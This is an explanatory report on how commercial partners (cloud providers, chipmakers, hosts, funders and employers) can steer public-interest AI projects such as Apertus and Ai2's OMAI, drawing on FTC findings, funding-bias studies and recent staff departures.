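# Keeping public-interest AI models accountable when they are built with commercial partners

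## What is a public-interest AI model, and why do companies take part in building it?

Apertus is a large language model, a program that learns from text how to produce text. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), after training it together on the centre's supercomputer, Alps. EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, names Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, as the most notable of the partners that added to the public funding.

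A public-interest AI model serves a stated public purpose and is accountable to a public body or to the public, whoever does the engineering. Apertus is one example. The reasons for building one vary. Sweden's GPT-SW3 began as a response to ChatGPT's weak Swedish, according to Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without going through a commercial provider, CSCS (2026) reports. Nearly all of these projects still rely on a commercial partner, a company that supplies money, chips, cloud computing, an existing model, staff or a way to reach users.

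A project's mandate is its written public purpose and the duties that follow from it. A parliament or governing board can change a mandate openly. Mandate drift happens when a project's work gradually moves away from its mandate without anyone openly deciding that it should. Suppose a university group has a mandate to serve a country's minority languages, but the company hosting its model has customers who mostly write English and want help with code. The group gets more feedback on code, does more testing on it, and plans its next version around it, even though the written mandate hasn't changed.

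### How a model is made and run

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion of them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it.

Developers begin by gathering data. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the tokens in languages other than English. They left out web pages whose owners were telling AI crawlers to stay away as of January 2025, including copies that others had made years earlier.

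Next comes pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a passage, the software compares the guess with the real text, and it adjusts the weights slightly so that the right answer becomes more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train a model and later to run it. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, put the main Apertus run at roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 processors at once. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU hour is one such chip running for one hour.)

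A pretrained model continues text but is poor at following instructions. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, then train it to produce the kinds of answers that people or other models rate higher. The Apertus team used material in 149 languages at this stage. Post-training usually costs far less than pretraining, but it matters a lot for accountability because developers use it to decide what the model refuses and how it handles controversial subjects.

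Finally, someone has to host the model, which means loading the weights onto chips and answering requests for as long as people send them. Engineers call this inference. Without it, as Tan and colleagues write, published weights "alone are inert" for almost everyone.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training code and the data, or enough about the data for others to rebuild it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most models described as open are only open-weight, and that their developers often disclose little about the data beyond its size. Subject to the licence, outsiders can run an open-weight model, adapt it and keep their copy if the developer stops publishing new ones. But they need a fully open model to check, at least in principle, what it learned from. Rebuilding such a model can take 6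 million GPU hours, which few people have, so in practice most users can inspect it but not rebuild it.

Neither kind of openness guarantees that the public benefits. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes an open licence from real access, which also requires data, hardware and expertise. At the time of the study, the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open software and data that help with development goals, had not recognised any AI system under its standard.

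### What makes a model public

In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of public AI models as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. They added that the same model with the same weights could be public, private or open-source. Determining whether a model is public therefore requires looking at the institution around it as well as its weights.

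The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for public investment in AI, turned this into three tests:

- Public access: everyone can use the essential capabilities, free or at cost.
- Public accountability: the project puts public benefit first, and the public has ultimate control over its development.
- Permanent public goods: the project has lasting funding, and no private party can later enclose what it has produced.

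The accountability test is the hardest of these to pass. Publishing a model meets much of the access test at once, but "ultimate control" requires a mechanism by which the public can make developers change direction. The network acknowledges that this mechanism is unsettled, and suggests regulators, citizens' assemblies and new corporate forms without choosing among them. It is more definite about the role of companies under the permanence test. It accepts philanthropic money and public-private partnerships for the initial investment, provided that mechanisms stop private funders from blocking accountability or closing off the result.

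The network also borrows the older idea of a public option from *The Public Option*, a book by the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott. A public option is a publicly provided service that people can choose to use alongside or instead of private ones, just as they can borrow books from a public library or buy their own. The network expects a public option for AI to help keep prices down and quality up, because customers could switch to it if a commercial provider raised its prices or let its service decline.

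That argument depends on people being willing to switch. Vincent and colleagues thought irrelevance was perhaps the biggest risk to public AI, because a public service must at least be competitive with private ones. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads and some real uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS announcement of version 1.5 that the project does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models. That is reasonable for a model that newsrooms and cantons build on, but it means Apertus probably puts little pressure on the price of the best commercial models.

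A public option is also a service, which model weights alone do not provide. For people without a server to run Apertus, the closest thing to a public option is the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that runs the model free of charge on donated computing power.

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), written for two European policy organisations, the Bertelsmann Stiftung and Open Future, sets out a more detailed scheme called the "gradient of publicness". It places projects on six levels rather than classing them simply as public or not. The levels are based on a project's attributes (is it accessible, open and able to work with other systems?), its functions (does it serve public goals?) and control (does the public oversee, fund or produce it?).

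| Level | What it covers | Example | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company-made components that anyone may use | PyTorch, AI software from Meta | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Company-run infrastructure with a public purpose | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Low |
| 3 | Public computing infrastructure | The EU's AI Factories | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Publicly provided components | Common Voice, Mozilla's speech data | High |
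| 5 | A complete public system on commercial compute | OLMo | Low, at least over compute |
| 6 | A complete public system on public compute | Alia, Spain's language model | Moderate to high |

OLMo, for example, scores high on attributes because the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the model's weights, code and training data. But the institute trained OLMo on Google's computing infrastructure and offers it through Google's cloud platform, so Sieker and colleagues put it at level 5.

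Public control, shown in the last column, does not rise with the level. OLMo ranks above the EU's supercomputers and Common Voice but is under less public control. The levels also reflect completeness and openness, which suits a policymaker deciding what to fund next. The control rating is more useful than the level for judging whether a company could steer a project.

### What companies supply, and why public bodies accept it

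Policy writers often describe AI as a stack of layers. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) lists five: compute, data, models, applications, and the software that runs through all of them. Companies supply something at every layer, though some of what they supply is much easier to replace than the rest.

Companies are very hard to avoid at the compute layer. Alps is a public machine, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise built its architecture and network, and Apertus ran on its Nvidia chips. Engineers from both companies co-wrote the account by Coles and colleagues, which describes many faults that the centre could not have fixed without the suppliers' help or access to their software. A flaw in one Nvidia library made large jobs almost certain to crash on starting. The Swiss team worked around it by using a newer version of the library until Nvidia updated its standard package. A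 public body without a supercomputer depends on companies even more, since it rents the whole machine.

Software is a milder case. The Apertus team built its training code on Megatron-LM, which Nvidia publishes, and PyTorch, which Meta originally developed. Both are open source, so the team could copy and modify them, and it would keep its copies if either company stopped supporting them.

Public AI projects can also use commercial models. To label its post-training data for filtering, the Apertus team tried several classifiers and chose one based on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The classifier's labels helped determine which examples Apertus was trained on, although Apertus did not start from Qwen's weights. Other public projects may use a company's model as their base, which Vincent and colleagues counted as a possible form of public AI.

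Companies have feedback from users, which public bodies mostly lack. When people correct a chatbot or rate its answers, they produce data that can be used to improve it. Tan and colleagues argue that this data stays inside each company's platform and adds to the lead of closed models over time. The Apertus researchers found a partial remedy in September 2026. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the Swiss company Proton will give them feedback volunteered by users of its AI assistant, Lumo.

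Cost explains much of this reliance. Tarkowski and Sieker cite figures that put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, far more than any university's budget. The most advanced chips come from very few suppliers, so even a well-funded public body has little choice about whom to buy from. Skilled engineers are also scarce. When one component of the Apertus design failed to run at scale, engineers at CSCS wrote custom GPU code that restored it and then made it about 20% faster. Few public institutions employ anyone with these skills, and people who have them can find well-paid work elsewhere.

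The cost of serving users is easier to overlook. Training is a large one-time cost, while hosting costs grow with every new user, so a public model becomes more expensive to run as it succeeds. According to the Public AI Network, builders without public compute have to publish their weights to give the public access, and they then still depend on outside funding while the companies that host their models earn money from them. CSCS now hosts Apertus 1.5 itself, but only for its own users and Swiss academics, so others need their own hardware or another host. Joshua Tan, the lead author of *Position*, is also lead maintainer of the Public AI Inference Utility and so has a stake in the case for publicly funded hosting, but hosting costs grow with use regardless.

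Companies take part because they can benefit commercially. Chipmakers and cloud providers sell computing capacity, and hosting companies get a product they did not have to train. Swisscom, for example, offers Apertus to its business customers on its own AI platform. Companies that release open software also benefit when others build around it. Tan and colleagues concede that public money for hosting would help firms such as Meta, because cheaper hosting leaves more profit for companies that sell applications.

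These costs do not make a partnership a mistake. Sieker and colleagues do not see dependence on commercial components as a problem in itself, since plenty of public infrastructure runs on things that companies sell. Tarkowski and Sieker go further and call full sovereignty over the stack "neither realistic nor desirable". They worry instead about a public sector that cannot set its own direction. By that measure, a cloud contract that no other provider could take over is more of a problem than a standard component sold by several companies, which is fairly harmless. Some people conclude from the same costs that governments should buy AI services from a commercial lab.

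### Accountability and independence

Debates about public AI tend to run three questions together:

- To whom does the project answer?
- Can it act against the wishes of its commercial partner?
- Can it act against the wishes of the government?

The first is about accountability, meaning who can demand an explanation and who can replace the people in charge or make them change course. The other two are about independence, and a project can have one kind of independence without the other. A ministry, for example, might train a model on its own machines with its own staff. It would answer to parliament through its minister, and no company could pressure it by threatening to leave, but the minister could order a change in how the model describes the last election. A foundation with a large endowment and its own data centre could refuse both companies and ministers, but it may answer to nobody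 outside its own board.

The main definitions blur these differences. Sieker and colleagues count public oversight, public funding and public production as forms of public control. A grant with no reporting duties would therefore seem to count towards control, although it gives the public very little say. A project in which ministers direct the daily work would also score well on control, despite having no protection from those ministers, because the gradient measures distance from the market but not from the government.

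The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, raised this second danger in its 2024 paper on public AI. It warned against depending too much on governments and public funding, and argued that neither large technology companies nor national governments should be able to decide AI's future alone. Sieker and colleagues reply that Mozilla does not offer concrete ways to reduce existing dependencies. That criticism seems fair, but reducing them is difficult because, for most projects, the obvious way to need a company less is to take more money from the state.

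The usual compromise is an arm's-length relationship, in which the funder or partner cannot direct day-to-day decisions. But a minister who cannot give orders to a project also cannot easily correct it when it neglects its purpose, and neither can voters. The project's mandate therefore needs to require it to report and explain its actions, and someone outside the project needs the power to enforce those duties.

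## How does a commercial partner gain influence over a public model?

A partner can change what a project does even when an arm's-length agreement stops it from giving orders. Suppose a cloud company supplies the chips for a university's model, and the university has to ask for more every spring. If the company's own product does badly on one of the university's tests, the staff may decide to publish something else first because they know they will soon have to ask for more chips, even if nobody at the company mentions the test.

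A partner can gain influence over a public model by supplying compute, a base model, hosting or money, by hiring the project's staff, and by keeping the terms of the deal secret. The best documents on how such deals work come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law and can compel companies to hand over information. In January 2024, it ordered five companies to do so for three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI models, and the other three companies sell them cloud computing. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff found in material up to September 2024. None of these partnerships is a public project, but public projects often rent compute from the same companies.

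### What the FTC found in three commercial deals

The cloud companies took equity in the developers and, in more than one deal, a share of their revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

At least one deal between a cloud company and an AI developer allowed the cloud company's executives to advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. FTC staff noted that companies used these rights to very different degrees.

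Exclusivity terms had more direct effects. OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. In at least one deal, the staff found a clause that required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud comparable to those it sold itself. The developer therefore couldn't release a new model itself before its partner could offer it, or reserve a much better version for its own customers.

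The developers also promised to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. FTC staff compiled these figures from public reporting:

| Deal | Investment | Cloud spending promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

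Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their deal. Under an amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally still launch on Microsoft's first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft keeps its 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

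Amazon and Anthropic have deepened their financial ties. Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and may invest up to $20 billion more, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article by 陆 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In return, Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, up from the $4 billion over five years required by its 2023 contract.

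The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how much to conclude from the staff's findings. In the FTC press release, Lina Khan, then the chair, warned that such partnerships can create lock-in and expose sensitive information. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the findings but, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the section on possible consequences as speculation from a quick study of three deals. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. Their objection applies to what the staff wrote about the cost of switching providers and the misuse of information, which the staff had presented as matters to watch, but not to the contract terms.

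### Compute and cloud credits

A partner that supplies compute decides how much the project gets, when, on which chips and at what price. The project then chooses its model size and number of experiments to fit those terms.

Much of the money in these deals returns to the investor. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends money on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon records that spending as revenue while keeping its shares in Anthropic. FTC staff call this "circular spending" and note that it may reduce what the investor stands to lose. One cloud company listed the chance to secure a large spending commitment as its first reason for a partnership. Another reasoned that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

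A commercial partner can receive more revenue from a partnership than it invested. By the end of June 2026, 陆 reports, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, and in the preceding twelve months alone it received $24.1 billion in revenue from its agreements with the company. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, puts the next quarter's revenue at $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft's profit is smaller because it has to pay for the data centres, and much of the money came from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

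Cloud credits, which are vouchers that a company's cloud accepts as payment, can eventually bring the company revenue. If a company gives a university $5 million in credits for two years, the gift probably costs the company less than that, because the face value reflects its selling price. The university stores its data on that cloud and writes its software to suit the chips there. When the credits run out, it must either start paying or move. If it pays, the company has gained a customer whose payments are ordinary revenue.

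Moving to another cloud provider can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to transfer its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the transfer was still going on 17 months later. Amazon and Google also design AI chips that customers can use only through those companies' clouds, so a project that relies on the chips would have to rewrite some of its software as well as move its data.

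Credits can still be a good bargain. Some of the discounts in the three deals were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, and a small project may have no other way to train a model. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed GPUs in short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. A public body with an annual budget is in a similar position. Outsiders can usually find out which machines a project used, and often the stated value of the credits, but seldom when the credits expire or what the project will pay afterwards.

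### A borrowed base model

Starting from a company's open-weight model saves a public project most of the cost of pretraining, but the company has already chosen the data and the mix of languages. The Apertus team left out web pages whose owners objected. A team that starts from a company's weights can't do this, because the company has already trained the model on whatever it collected. Post-training can change how the model answers a question about a disputed border, but it is less effective at adding what the model never learned.

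A public project that builds on a company's model is also bound by the model's licence. Tan and colleagues point out that the licence for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, contains restrictive terms and is explicitly revocable. Meta could also attach stricter terms to future models or stop releasing them, so a ministry that built the first version of its model on Llama might not be able to use Llama for the second. Restrictions can apply even when a project doesn't use a company's weights. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, which could deprive a public project of a cheap source of training examples.

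This influence is fairly easy to see if the project publishes its model's lineage, the record of which earlier models, data and code went into it. It is also limited, because under a permissive licence the project can keep running its copy whatever the company does next. Some borrowing hardly matters. For example, the Apertus team could have replaced its Alibaba-based classifier with another one it tried.

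### Hiring the people who understand the model

A company that can pay several times a university salary has some control over who stays on a public project. When a lead engineer leaves, the project may drop the work that only they understood. Staff who remain may be reluctant to criticise a company they hope to join.

The FTC's staff described three cases from 2024 in which a start-up made a deal with a large cloud company and the start-up's chief executive went to work there. Inflection's chief executive took charge of Microsoft AI, Character.ai's became a vice-president at Google, and Adept's went to run an AI unit at Amazon. Nonprofits can lose people to companies too, as departures from the Allen Institute for AI have shown. Employees can also share knowledge with a partner without changing employer. At least one of the three partnerships let employees work inside the other company,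 and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical know-how.

Commercial influence grew more gradually in llama.cpp, an open-source program that lets people run language models on their own computers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 accepted changes to its code between March 2023 and March 2026. Individuals with no company behind them made about 65% of the changes in the early months and about 30% by 2026. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, whose business depends on people using its site to find and download models. The program is still open, but a company with an interest in how it develops now pays its main developers.

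The change also brought benefits. Chipmakers' contributions helped llama.cpp, which at first ran only on ordinary processors, to run on 17 types of hardware. Individuals' falling share of contributions doesn't mean that they did less, because company contributions may have grown faster. We can't tell from the study which features the developers would have chosen with a different employer. Outsiders face the same limit with other projects, because they can follow job moves and code changes but not the plans that people quietly abandoned.

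### Hosting, user data and terms of service

The company that hosts a model can learn what people use it for, within the limits of its contract and privacy law. It also sets the terms of service and can often decide when to retire a version. Developers plan improvements around the problems they know about. If the host shares figures only on its paying business customers, a public team will know much more about those customers' needs than about the needs of schools or local councils.

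All three cloud companies in the FTC study run platforms on which customers can choose among many developers' models. At least one made business decisions using data on how often customers chose its own models and other developers' models. This affects even developers who have no partnership with the platform's owner, because the owner can see the demand for any model offered there. One company also had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

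Public services that rely on commercial clouds already face the risk that their host will change the terms. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) compares organisations that produce basic climate data with those that turn it into advice for cities, farmers and businesses. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which belongs to the first group, runs AI on its own machines under agreements between governments. Many of the advisory services run on American commercial clouds. Their hosts can change the terms of service without their consent, and the US CLOUD Act can let American authorities demand data that these companies hold in Europe. The paper's risk ratings are the judgements of four assessors, so they indicate where a service is vulnerable, not how often hosts have imposed new terms.

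Control of hosting can also weaken outside scrutiny. Tan and colleagues warn that companies may monitor what auditors do with a model and can withdraw their access, and researchers often can't confirm that they are testing the version the public uses. A public project can avoid much of this by publishing its weights and using several hosts. For example, Swisscom and the Public AI Inference Utility both offer Apertus, so neither can see all of its users or cut them all off.

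### Funding conditions, and what sponsors get without asking

Commercial partners often fund work on a particular subject. A company might offer a national laboratory money for a model that reads medical records, which falls well within the laboratory's mandate. The best engineers then spend their time on medicine, and the minority-language work that is also in the mandate is neglected without anyone deciding that it should be. Outsiders see a useful medical model but can't see what the laboratory might have built instead. Funding may also come with conditions about equipment. At least one cloud company in the FTC study saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major developer didn't train only on a competitor's chips.

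A funder's conditions do little harm when its interests match the public purpose, as when a telephone company pays for better recognition of regional dialects. A harder question is whether paying for work changes its results. The evidence on this is much better in medicine than in AI.

Lundh and colleagues wrote *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. They reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000. The reviewers pooled the comparisons as risk ratios, where 1 means an outcome was equally common in both groups and 1.27 means it was 27% more common among sponsored studies.

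| Outcome in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence, where rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | |
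| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 | |

If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 63 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The interval for harms is too wide to support a conclusion either way.

Sponsored studies were no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Their results still tended to favour the sponsor, which a check of those methods alone would not have revealed. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways the reviewers suggested this could happen, including how researchers frame the question, analyse the data, choose which results to report and word the conclusion. A sponsor can influence any of these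 choices by giving instructions, but researchers who know who is paying can also favour the sponsor without being told to. The pooled figures can't separate these two explanations, or rule out that companies tend to pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work.

Mixed funding, which is closer to the situation of a public AI project, may reduce the tendency of results to favour the sponsor without removing it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. The figure was 79% even among trials with no author from industry. However, the comparison includes no group of wholly independent trials, and highly cited trials may be unusually likely to have positive results.

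*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a 2013 review of 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre, found no significant link between funding and conclusions, but it is weak evidence against such a link. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding. The ratio between these rates is about 1.26, close to Cochrane's, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from chance.

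The Cochrane figures don't show how large the effect is in AI. A drug company usually sponsors a test of the product it wants to sell, whereas a cloud company may have little interest in how well a public model translates Romansh. The parallel is closest when a public team evaluates something its partner sells, such as a chip, a base model or a competing chatbot. AI researchers then have at least as much freedom as medical researchers, since they choose the test questions, the rival models, the prompts and the results that go in the summary. It would be surprising if money had no effect on those choices.

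### Confidential terms

A partner that can keep a contract secret has some control over who can object to it. Legislators may approve a partnership based on a summary, and another public body negotiating with the same company can't tell whether its own offer is fair. If a project has never published a comparison with its partner's model, readers can't know whether the team lacked time or agreed not to publish one.

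Even the FTC has made the terms of these deals only partly public. Its staff found that one deal gave a cloud company input into some aspect of the developer's business, but the public version of their findings redacts which aspect. Microsoft's April 2026 announcement omits both the share of revenue that OpenAI pays and the cap on the total. The commonly cited share of 20% comes from an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC, according to Quartz (2026).

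Companies have a reasonable case for keeping prices confidential. A supplier that gives a university a large discount doesn't want every other customer to demand the same, and might offer a smaller discount if it had to publish the figure. That argument is much weaker for terms on exclusivity, advance notice or the right to publish results, which reveal little about price.

Secrecy also weakens the best reason to trust a partner, which is that it has a reputation to lose. Governments are large customers, and many of them would worry if a cloud company openly punished a university for an awkward finding. That alone may well be enough to make the company keep its promises. But customers can't react to a punishment they don't see. If the company cut off a training run halfway through, it would make the news. If it instead offered fewer credits at the next renewal, under terms that nobody outside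 had read, that would look like an ordinary business decision.

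## What has happened to public AI projects that took commercial partners?

The three deals the FTC studied were all between companies. No study as thorough exists for public projects, so the evidence about them comes mostly from announcements, news reports and the models themselves. OMAI in the United States, Apertus in Switzerland, the international nonprofit Current AI and Singapore's SEA-LION cover a fair range of partnerships. For each project, the questions are who can change its purpose, who holds the weights, what it would lose if the partner left, and what has changed so far.

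### OMAI at the Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) began OMAI, the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, in August 2025. (Multimodal models handle images and other data as well as text.) The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, is contributing $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia is contributing $77 million. According to NSF, Ai2 will make fully open models, trained on scientific data and literature, for American researchers who can no longer afford to build their own. NSF's award summary, *Research Infrastructure*, also describes a long-term plan to offer all this to researchers as a service at little or no cost. OMAI would then be a public option for science as well as a source of models to download.

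NSF has the strongest formal means of holding Ai2 to this purpose. Its award is a cooperative agreement, a type of federal funding in which the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. The agreement runs until July 2030, and by June 2026 NSF had formally committed only $18.1 million of its $75 million, so it should be able to withhold later money if Ai2 neglects the mandate. A government with different priorities could use the same power to steer the project away from this purpose. NSF's announcement already presents OMAI as part of a White House plan for American dominance in AI.

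Ai2's board chooses the chief executive and oversees the rest of the institute's work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that a scientific advisory committee helps decide which research fields OMAI serves first. NSF's announcement mentions no such role for Nvidia, but the company is providing slightly more than half of the budget. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* reports that part of this contribution consists of Nvidia's latest computer systems and the software to run models on them. As with cloud credits, the stated value of these products is probably higher than what they cost Nvidia.

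Ai2 publishes the models' weights, data and code, so anyone can keep a copy. If Nvidia left, OMAI would keep its models but lose its source of new chips, its software support and any part of the $77 million still to come. It might or might not keep its current computing cluster, which Ai2 switched on in May 2026. A cloud company, Cirrascale, manages the cluster, which is near Austin, Texas. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), which announced the cluster, does not name its owner.

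Moving to another company's chips looks feasible, at least for smaller models. Ai2 (2026) reports that Google repeated the pretraining of a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 on its own chips. Google had a commercial reason to show that this works, and it is still unclear who would pay for the chips. But nobody outside Ai2 could have tried this if the training code had been secret.

### Who left Ai2, and what it has released since

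Ai2 announced on 12 March 2026 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, but that the cost made this "really hard" at a nonprofit. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two research leaders. One of the research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi, co-led OLMo and was a co-principal investigator on OMAI.

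By May, at least ten people from Ai2 had joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". The number is small for an organization of roughly 200 employees, but those who left included many of the people who knew how to train its flagship model.

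Ai2's main private funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, may have been changing course at the same time. Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, left instructions to create the $3.1 billion foundation. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with funding for individual proposals, and that they expected it to favour practical applications of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy. The anonymous account is plausible because it would explain why model builders left when Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded. If it is right, the fund put more visible pressure on Ai2's purpose than Nvidia did, even though the fund is a charity with nothing to sell.

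The reported departures were to Microsoft, which did not fund OMAI and had no obligations to the project. Nvidia, the commercial partner, supplied the chips it had promised. Safeguards limiting Nvidia's influence, however well drafted, would not have stopped anyone from accepting an offer from Microsoft.

In 2025 Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, sat on Ai2's board, according to GeekWire's *What’s next for the Allen Institute for AI*. GeekWire's reports on Microsoft's hiring of Ai2 researchers don't connect it to his board seat, and the researchers joined a team under a different Microsoft executive. Still, a board can't talk freely about how to keep its best researchers while an executive of a likely employer is present.

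Hajishirzi's position shows how hard it can be to separate a project from an outside company. Hajishirzi remained a professor at the University of Washington, and in April 2026 Ai2's project page, *NSF OMAI*, still listed Hajishirzi as the university's co-principal investigator. The page may have been out of date, but if Hajishirzi still held the role, someone on Microsoft's payroll was helping to lead a public project in Microsoft's field.

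Ai2 has repeatedly described its mission as unchanged, but this is weak evidence that it kept to its mandate after members of its team left. The results it listed when it switched on the cluster don't add much. Ai2 had released the main ones between December 2025 and March 2026, so the people who left had probably done much of the work.

Ai2's releases since October are more informative. That month it published new software for training large models and announced that the next OLMo was in pretraining. It published four more pieces of work in the week of 30 November. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the first, a set of five small language models with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies saved partway through training, and researchers can use them to see when a model acquires an ability. The next day Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a fully open model that carries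 out research tasks. On 3 December it released Molmo 3, which interprets images and three-dimensional scenes and also has open weights, data and code (Wiggers, *Molmo 3*, 2026).

Outsiders can check for themselves whether Ai2 is still open by downloading these models and looking at what comes with them. One possible exception is AstaBrief, a model released in October that writes scientific reports with citations. Ai2 describes it only as open-weight.

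So far, the promise of openness has held even though much of the team has left. Some continuity in leadership helped. Noah Smith has led OMAI from the start and stayed at Ai2, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, came back. Openness probably helped too. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work, most of which a closed company never publishes. New staff at Ai2 can read much of what their predecessors tried, and so can anyone else who wants to continue the work.

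It is less certain that Ai2 can still build large models. The biggest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion weights and DR Tulu 2 has 4 billion, compared with 70 billion for the larger Apertus. Researchers had asked Ai2 for small models they could study on modest hardware, so these serve science. But NSF is also paying for powerful, up-to-date models, and Ai2 expected to deliver the first major one about 18 months into the project, which would be around February 2027.

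Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for OLMo and also left in 2026, gives some reason for doubt. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert recalls never getting a big post-training project going after OLMo 3's release in November 2025, and judges that fully open post-training methods are about as far behind as they have ever been and falling further behind. That judgment is about the whole field, and Lambert expects Ai2's research culture to survive "the rebuild". But if the next OLMo is much weaker than open-weight models of its size, scientists who want the best available tool will use something else, and OMAI will have stayed open without doing much of what NSF is paying for.

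Ai2 has meanwhile accepted money from another company. Google is giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn Google's AI weather model NeuralGCM into an open-source tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). Google is supplying the base model as well as the money, and the grant pays for work on one subject. It also fits the turn towards applied work that GeekWire's sources predicted. But Ai2 was already working on climate, the sum is small beside OMAI's $152 million, and Ai2 plans to release the training code. One such grant falls well short of mandate drift, though several in a row, while work on OLMo slowed, could suggest it.

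### Apertus and Swisscom

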